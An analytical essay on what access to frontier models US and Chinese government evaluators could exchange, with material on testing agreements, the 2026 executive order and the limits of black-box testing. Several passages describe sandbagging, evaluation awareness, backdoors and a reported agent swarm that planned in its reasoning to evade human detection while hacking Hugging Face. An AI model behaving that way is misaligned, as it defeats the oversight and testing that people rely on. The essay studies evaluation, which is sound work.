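# Levels of model access that rival governments could grant each other's AI evaluators

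## Model access and why rival governments might exchange it

Model access is what an AI developer lets an outsider do with a model to test it. The outsider may only be able to send questions and read answers, or may be able to retrain the model, record its internal calculations, or work with the files that make it run. Governments care about the difference because they now test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and a tester with little access can miss a capability. Companies have so far granted such access mostly to institutes of their own government or of an ally. In 2026 the United States and China, whose companies build the most powerful models, opened an official dialogue on AI. Neither has publicly promised the other's evaluators access to a model. Whether they could do so depends on what each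 form of access shows the evaluators and what burdens it places on both sides.

### What there is to examine

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training to improve its predictions. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without the owner's involvement and without paying to train it.

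When a user sends a prompt, the program combines it with the weights in layer after layer of arithmetic. The intermediate results are the activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities by giving a token with logit z the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the possible tokens' logits. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, and the tokens it adds make up the output. Gradients measure how much a small change in a weight or an input would change a chosen result. Developers use them in training, and an evaluator can use them to search for a prompt that defeats the model's refusals.

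Companies that sell a model to the public train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its users. A test of the public product therefore measures the model and these safeguards together, which is appropriate for some purposes. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, and users keep finding ways around refusals, so evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" model, a version without the refusal training.

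A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something harmful or help a person do it. Evaluators may ask the model specialist questions about pathogens, have it try to break into a practice network, or give it a long task to carry out alone. Much of the work is elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to get the model to show the full extent of an ability. Poor elicitation leads to false negatives, which are results that miss a dangerous capability the model has.

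### Who does the testing

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also began as a safety institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The two have tested models together before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies that developed them. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work.

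China has no single body of this kind. The China AI Safety and Development Association was set up in early 2025 as the counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies with no large testing staff. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks on Chinese models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closer to what the British and Americans do. It has tested whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they deceive or replicate themselves. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, requires a security assessment before a chatbot is released to the public, but the assessment mostly covers forbidden content.

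These differences would matter in a negotiation. The Shanghai laboratory builds models itself, so an American company that admitted its staff would be giving a competitor access. China could object to CAISI because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese firms.

### Four levels of access

The table defines the four levels by what the evaluator may do, and adds where the model usually runs.

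| Level | What the evaluator may do | Sees the inner state | Changes the weights | Usual place of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Send inputs and see outputs | No | No | Owner's servers, through an interface (API) |
| Fine-tuning access | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data | No | Yes | Owner's servers, through an interface |
| Internals access | Read, and perhaps alter, activations, logits and gradients | Yes | No | Owner's servers, through an interface or on site |
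| On-premise weight access | Work directly with the weights | Yes | Yes | Machines that the owner, or an agreed facility, controls |

The rows are not cumulative, so a host could sensibly grant fine-tuning access without internals access, or the reverse. An evaluator with fine-tuning access uploads examples, the owner's computers train a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator can then question the altered copy without seeing any activations. Internals access lets an evaluator watch the activations change from prompt to prompt, and perhaps overwrite some of them during a run, but the weights stay the same.

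The levels also mix depth, which is what the evaluator may see and change, with custody, which is whose machines hold the model. The two can vary independently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator may run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In the paper's comparison of methods, such an evaluator can otherwise do everything to the model that one with full access can, so depth is at its maximum without any change in custody. Two governments could also change custody without adding depth, by placing a model in a facility in a third country but letting visitors only type questions.

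For rival governments, the most useful distinction here is probably between depth of access and custody of the model. Evaluators need deep access to find dangers, but owners most fear losing custody. If deep access always meant giving up custody, the governments would have little to negotiate.

Which version of the model the evaluator gets is a separate choice from depth and custody. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts several things as black-box access that no ordinary customer receives: the helpful-only model, checkpoints (copies saved during training), the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), and the ability to switch the filters off. An evaluator who can question a helpful-only model may learn more about how dangerous the model is than one who can fine-tune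 the public version through an interface that rejects harmful training data.

Much of the literature uses "grey-box" for partial and "white-box" for full access to a model's inner workings, but authors draw the line in different places. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as a white-box method and mark it as unavailable to a grey-box evaluator. Charnock and colleagues classify training on custom data as grey-box and training with a custom loss function, the formula that determines what the training rewards, as white-box. Yet their one-line definition of white-box access includes the ability to fine-tune. An agreement that promised "grey-box access" without listing the permitted operations would invite a dispute over fine-tuning.

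### Information and time

An evaluator who has access to the model but knows nothing about it, or has only three days, will not get far. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. They sort information into four types: training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal tests, and its safety measures. For each type they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For internal tests, minimal disclosure is a bare assertion, perhaps a yes or no, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Comprehensive disclosure would include the full internal reports and transcripts.

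Charnock and colleagues use the three aspects to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each adding to the one before. They tie the levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatory companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not specify what that means in practice, and Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to its wording based on their own reading.

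| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, helpful-only versions, checkpoints, chain of thought, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the filters themselves |
| Information | Standing instructions to the model, topics in and out of the training data, assertions about internal tests, details of safety measures | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings, description of internal test methods | Adds breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
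| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a release with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its value comes from models whose weights are public.

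Expectation and practice differ most in the row on time. Under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues' lowest level would thus give evaluators roughly four times as long as some of the best-known ones were getting. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a failed run. A longer window delays the release and gives the company more time to change the model, so the version being tested may no longer be the one it sells.

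Deeper access can make up for some lost time. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can read log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token) can calculate the probability of that exact answer in a single pass. However, deeper access cannot always substitute for time. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, is very hard to find from outputs alone, and Charnock and colleagues think this is true even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

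They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies, because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle the remaining security risks. That is plausible for an evaluator from the same country. The legal safeguards are non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of conduct, which work because the company can sue. A company could hardly count on a court to restrain a rival state's institute. That leaves the technical and physical protections, so the problem is again one of custody.

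### The US–China dialogue in 2026

The talks began with a summit in Beijing in May. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Accounts differ on how firmly the two countries committed to further talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that they agreed in Beijing to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

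The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI in September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews.com, reproduces the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Each establishes the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", sets the next exchange for November, and provides for a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither text covers testing.

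In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest that either government has publicly come to discussing model access. But best practices are methods, such as how to write a test or judge a result, and a country can share all of them without giving foreign evaluators access to a model. The statement was also an American expectation, with no matching Chinese commitment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list pre-release testing.

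Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Neither account mentions model testing, access, or a session of the new dialogue. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

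No official text in this series includes a promise of access to models. The September texts provide for an exchange of views and a channel for warnings, Bessent's speech adds an exchange of methods, and the published results from Shenzhen concern human control.

### Why go beyond an exchange of methods

An incident channel works only once something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri made this point after Shenzhen in a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"). He proposed that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Shared methods would help with that, but two governments can agree on a test and still be unable to tell how the other's model performed on it, or whether anyone ran it. Each government would have to either get access for its own evaluators or trust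 what the other reports.

The case for admitting a rival's evaluators is that AI harms can cross borders. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen endangers both countries, whoever built it. Autonomous attacks on computer systems have already happened. Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that calls for independent safety evaluations grew after such incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the proposed warning system does not need strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities. One could say the same of testing, but with less confidence, because testing requires far more of the host country than answering a telephone does.

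Washington would also have a more self-interested motive. Former US officials told Chow that talks on AI safety offer valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Model access would offer much more. Beijing can make the same calculation about Washington, and each side would lose secrecy as the other gained insight.

The dispute over distillation, training one model on another's outputs, shows how sensitive even ordinary use of a model has become. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. An American official who believes the accusation will be somewhat suspicious if a Chinese institute asks to run thousands of test queries. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought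 cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Model access would hardly qualify unless both sides knew fairly exactly what information they would be exchanging.

### Four questions for every level

Before a government grants or requests a level of access, it needs to know what dangers testing at that level can reveal, what sensitive information the visiting evaluators could learn, what sensitive information they could give away, and whether the model they are shown is the real one.

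The risk of testing with limited access is a false negative, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. A finding that a model can plan an attack holds however shallow the access was, but a failure to find that ability is only as reliable as the search. A government that relied on such a negative result could be worse off than one that had never tested.

Access can leak more than the weights to a visiting evaluator. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can sometimes work out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. Anyone who stress-tests the filters learns how to get past them. The evaluator might also use the model for its own purposes, since a helpful-only version lent for a test of hacking skills can help with real hacking.

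Discussions of company audits focus less on what the evaluator reveals, because an auditor usually has few secrets to keep from its client, whereas a government institute has many. The institute's questions about pathogens or network intrusion may draw on classified knowledge, and they reveal what its experts consider feasible and worrying. If the model runs on the host's servers, the host can record every question and make use of the record. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

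The host may also withhold its strong model and present a weaker one, or one with the dangerous knowledge trained out. Even an honest host cannot rule out sandbagging, in which the model underperforms on a test it could pass, or evaluation awareness, in which the model recognises a test and behaves differently. Domestic evaluators face these problems too, but they can often talk to the company's staff, and the company remains subject to its government after the test. A foreign evaluator with only API access receives text and must trust the host about which weights produced it.

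## What the British and American testing agreements grant

The access that companies give American and British government testers is the closest evidence of what a rival's evaluators could expect. An American company is unlikely to offer a Chinese institute more than it offers the British one. The Chinese institute might still ask for more, because it would want proof of which model it was testing, while the British institute can take the company's word.

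### The first agreements, 2024

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandum of understanding with each company gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. Either company could therefore stop sharing models without breaking a contract.

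Later that year, the American and British institutes published their first joint tests, which covered OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both institutes tested each model before its release. In 2026, the White House asked for a rule that American officials must finish first, which would have made such joint work difficult.

### The terms since May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five companies. Like the 2024 agreements, these let the government evaluate models before and after public release and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that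 the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

NIST's announcement summarises the agreements without reproducing their text. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model learns how far the company's research is ahead of its products, regardless of what the test shows about danger. The US government presumably wants its own officials to know that, and NIST says the agreements support a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A Chinese company would therefore have reason to regard a visit from CAISI as partly intelligence gathering, and an American company could suspect the same of Chinese evaluators.

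Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this wording doesn't specify how much they remove. "Removed safeguards" could mean that a company switches off the filters around a model but leaves its refusal training in place, or that it supplies a helpful-only model. The two may behave quite differently when an evaluator asks about weapons. "Frequently" also implies that developers sometimes provide models with their safeguards intact.

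The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. In a classified setting, evaluators can use secret knowledge in their questions without leaving a record on a company's ordinary servers. NIST did not explain how this works. A company might install the model on government machines, which would give the government custody of the weights. Or the evaluators might connect to the company's own secure machines, and the company would keep custody.

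Rivals would find it hard to copy either arrangement. It is very unlikely that American evaluators would bring classified questions into a facility under Chinese control, or that a Chinese company would install an unreleased model on a classified American network. Visiting evaluators would probably have to leave out their most sensitive questions, so their tests would be weaker than a domestic institute's even with the same access to the model.

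### The June 2026 order

A month after the CAISI agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It created a second channel for access, run mainly by security agencies.

Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the development of a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to covered models, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners"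 who get the models early. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as requiring a licence to develop or release models.

The government's access lasts for up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners. The public may have to wait longer, though accounts of the order often describe the period as 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the EU Code's 20, but this is a maximum, and a developer could offer a week. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

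The framework is also narrower than CAISI's agreements. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not reach the threshold. On 4 August, the day officials went over the framework with companies at the White House, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing sources, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

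### What the government has declined to disclose

The companies at that meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration had no plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. The framework is supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property that apply while the government has a model. These are the rules another government would most want to read before drafting its own. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

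On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued four government bodies to enforce a freedom-of-information request. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group wanted the testing framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. The group later narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

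The government refused to release the records on 30 October and provided an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and claimed that all of them were exempt from disclosure. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft of the executive order, which the government cited as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government's grounds for withholding the framework included national security, and it argued that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

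The earliest message about trusted partners in the index is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework document, so officials were clearing recipients before they had finished the rules. The framework document is seven pages long, which is short for one that has to cover eligibility, security, intellectual property and the choice of partners, so it may leave the depth of access to be settled with each company. It is not public whether the British institute is among the partners named in the 28 messages.

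Participation is formally voluntary, but companies have reason to take part. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. That same month OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government must now also approve the lists of partners who get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models, according to CNBC's sources. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

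### How deep the access goes

The table compares the published descriptions with the deeper levels of access.

| Arrangement | Access described in public | Fine-tuning, internals or weights |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2024 memoranda | Major new models, before and after release | Not mentioned |
| CAISI's agreements since May 2026 | The same, often with reduced or removed safeguards, and in classified settings if needed | Not mentioned |
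| Framework under the June 2026 order | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Terms secret |
| British institute's arrangements with companies | Voluntary testing before release | Not mentioned in press accounts |

Everything in the middle column could be done through an API, although none of the descriptions specifies one. The only firmly documented grant is therefore black-box access, including to model versions that ordinary customers don't get. NIST's announcements don't mention the raw chain of thought either.

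The institutes may still get deeper access. Press releases are a poor guide to technical terms, and a company may grant fine-tuning or internals access for a particular test without announcing it. A government may also have held weights on its own machines for tests in classified settings. The best evidence against routine deep access is that, as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box test of a closed model by an outsider. But their statement doesn't rule out fine-tuning on custom data, which they class as grey-box, and it predates CAISI's renegotiated terms.

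The secrecy around these agreements is an obstacle to a US–China negotiation. If Chinese officials asked for the access that Britain gets, they could not tell from the public record what that access includes. American officials could offer "allied terms" and supply much less than Britain receives.

### How Britain lost early access and regained it

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and restricted it to approved organisations because the model had relaxed safeguards. The British institute was not approved. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model for testing, although similar American organisations had access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before a release. The institute had tested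 Mythos 5 earlier in the year and published a report on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by that model.

At first nobody explained the decision. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. But Britain had not lost access altogether. When asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office pointed to OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra the institute had tested the week before, ahead of its public release.

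On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also helped design the June framework. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic appeared to have complied. In announcing Mythos 5.1, the company had said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and had promised to work with the US government on extending access to other partners at home and abroad. The request is therefore the most likely reason for the missing test, though Anthropic declined to comment.

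Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the request as applying to these models too, and counted it as the institute's second setback that month. The hold concerned early access and did not stop the institute from testing a model after its public release, but by then a finding could no longer delay the release.

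The administration gave two reasons. A senior official told Politico it was "because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The official also said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This second reason is stronger than the first, which is a claim of ownership that would justify almost any restriction. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start in repairing their own systems, and each additional organisation that receives it is another place from which it could leak or be misused. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the request to the administration's concern about the cyber risks of increasingly capable models.

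The claim that this was already the policy for every model is harder to assess. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That is consistent with the official's account if American officials had tested it first, since a rule about the order of testing would still let the British institute test a model before release, but with less time. If American officials had not tested it first, the White House introduced a new restriction in September and described it as an old one.

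On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request after a short hold, and that developers could again share models with the British before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government confirmed that its institute would keep its early access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this. He also credited a recent summit that King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives.

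Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. He was more careful when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, replying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan (2026) reported both remarks in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* but did not give the arrangement's terms, so it is unclear whether the British may now start testing at the same time as the Americans or have only a promise that American testing will leave them enough time.

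In the same speech, Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks. Two pilot projects had already used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Britain evidently wanted a defensive head start, which was also the White House's stated reason for going first.

### Would a rival need the same consent?

If Britain can lose access at the American government's request, a Chinese institute surely could too. The episode supports this inference fairly well, because Anthropic had never before left the British out of testing ahead of a release, so its willingness had probably not changed. The American government withheld its consent, and it did not need to pass a law or issue a public order to do so. A Chinese institute would need the consent of both the company and the American government, and it would have neither Britain's alliance with Washington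 nor its record of testing with the companies.

The security reason also applies more strongly to a rival. American officials wanted time to secure US systems before a friendly institute saw the models, and China is one of the countries they want to secure those systems against. By this reasoning, they would let Chinese evaluators see a model with strong hacking skills only after the main American networks had patched the flaws it could find, which might be long after its release. The argument is weaker for tests of biological risk, where the host gains much less from a few weeks alone with the model. A first exchange might therefore have better prospects if it left out hacking tests.

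But nobody needs consent to test an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Axios noted that CAISI had published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The British AI Security Institute found that the open models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Western institutes can therefore examine some of China's strongest models as deeply as they like once the developers have published them. The host's consent still matters for closed models, and for any model before its release.

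Britain was also in a weak bargaining position because it had few models of its own to withhold in return. Narayan acknowledged this weakness in the remark about relying on someone else's technology. China has models that American evaluators would like to see before release, so each government could respond to a suspension by suspending access itself. This might make both more reluctant to interrupt the exchange, but a dispute over a single model might equally end access on both sides, and the two governments are not allies whose goodwill could restore it in three weeks.

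The 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, and a White House request was enough to interrupt British testing. The United States and China could instead agree in advance which models each would show, at what level of access and how long before release. Each government could still break such an agreement or withdraw from it, but the other would know at once. The White House's September request, by contrast, became known through a press report.

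## Black-box access through an API

Most outside testing of closed models is black-box testing through an application programming interface (API), which the host can cut off at any moment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance that an audit of an AI company can provide, and describes the lowest as the best that current practice achieves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. A rival's evaluators would want that assurance from the start, so black-box access would be less useful to them than it is to a friendly institute.

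### From the public product to visible reasoning

The weakest form of black-box access is an ordinary customer account with all safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues note that the usage limits on such accounts can prevent evaluators from running enough trials to get a statistically significant result. A Chinese institute would need an exception even for this level of access, because Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

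Pre-release access lets an evaluator run the same test while the company can still withhold the model. The evaluator need not see any more of the model than a customer would later.

If the host switches off the filters, classifiers no longer screen prompts and answers. The evaluator can then compare results with and without the filters to estimate how much protection they give. The model itself can still refuse to answer, which prevents the evaluator from learning what it would have said. In OpenAI's 2025 tests for made-up facts, Anthropic's models declined up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI attributed these refusals mostly to uncertainty, but refusals on safety grounds hide the model's answers in the same way. A helpful-only version of the model removes most of those safety refusals.

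Raw reasoning adds evidence about why a model gave an answer. An evaluator who can read it is more likely to distinguish a model that cannot solve a problem from one that solves it and holds back. The reasoning can also reveal a model's intentions. According to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* (roughly, "Musk proposes a new approach to AI safety"), Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had planned in their reasoning how to avoid human detection. An evaluator who saw only the agents' final outputs could easily have missed that plan.

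The host can choose each of these settings separately. It could offer a public model with its reasoning visible, or an unreleased model with every filter on, and call either black-box access.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from some pool, sends them to a model, and gets no dangerous answer. If the model fails with probability p on each prompt and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

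(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator runs n independent trials through the API without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be zero, but a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the evaluator would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

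The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator who asks 100 questions 100 times each has run 10,000 trials but sampled only 100 questions. If failure depends mainly on the question, the bound is closer to 3 in 100.

Even a correctly calculated bound holds only for the pool that the prompts came from. If 1 per cent of real requests are of a type missing from the pool, and the model fails on half of them, the overall failure rate is at least 0.5 per cent. That is almost 17 times the bound, and it means at least half a million failures in 100 million uses. If a share w of real requests falls outside the pool, the failure rate could be as high as about w + 3/n even after a test with no failures, and more testing reduces only the 3/n term.

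Attackers make this worse because they search for a prompt that works instead of drawing prompts at random, and they can then reuse it as often as they like, however rare such prompts were in the pool. Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave differently on test prompts than on real ones.

The 3/n bound is therefore most useful for estimating how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use. A government worried about weapons usually wants to know whether the model can do a certain thing at all, and for that the quality of the prompts matters more than the number of clean trials.

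### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on black-box tests in 2024, before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length. Some of their premises now hold less well, at least for evaluators who get the stronger forms of black-box access.

The number of possible inputs is so vast that evaluators must guess which ones matter. Tests built on such guesses have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and backdoors. No finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 3/n bound, for example, assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts. A helpful-only model makes the search easier because the evaluator can see what the model can do without first finding a jailbreak, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor unless someone tries the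 trigger.

Casper and colleagues also object that an evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study the parts of a system separately, and may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. This objection was fair for tests of the public product, but a host largely answers it by letting evaluators turn off the filters and query a helpful-only version.

Results also depend on how the evaluator writes the prompts. In one set of its 2025 tests of Claude, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had developed to make particular OpenAI models break their standing instructions. Claude did better than OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the attacks were aimed at its models. American evaluators who had practised on American models would face the same difficulty with a closed Chinese model, and could mistake the failure of ill-suited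 prompts for evidence of safety. If they could see the model's reasoning, they might notice the problem, but they would still need better prompts.

A model's explanations are also unreliable. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Raw reasoning is better evidence than a justification requested afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and draws on it when answering. But the model can leave steps out, and an evaluator who sees only text cannot check that the reasoning is complete.

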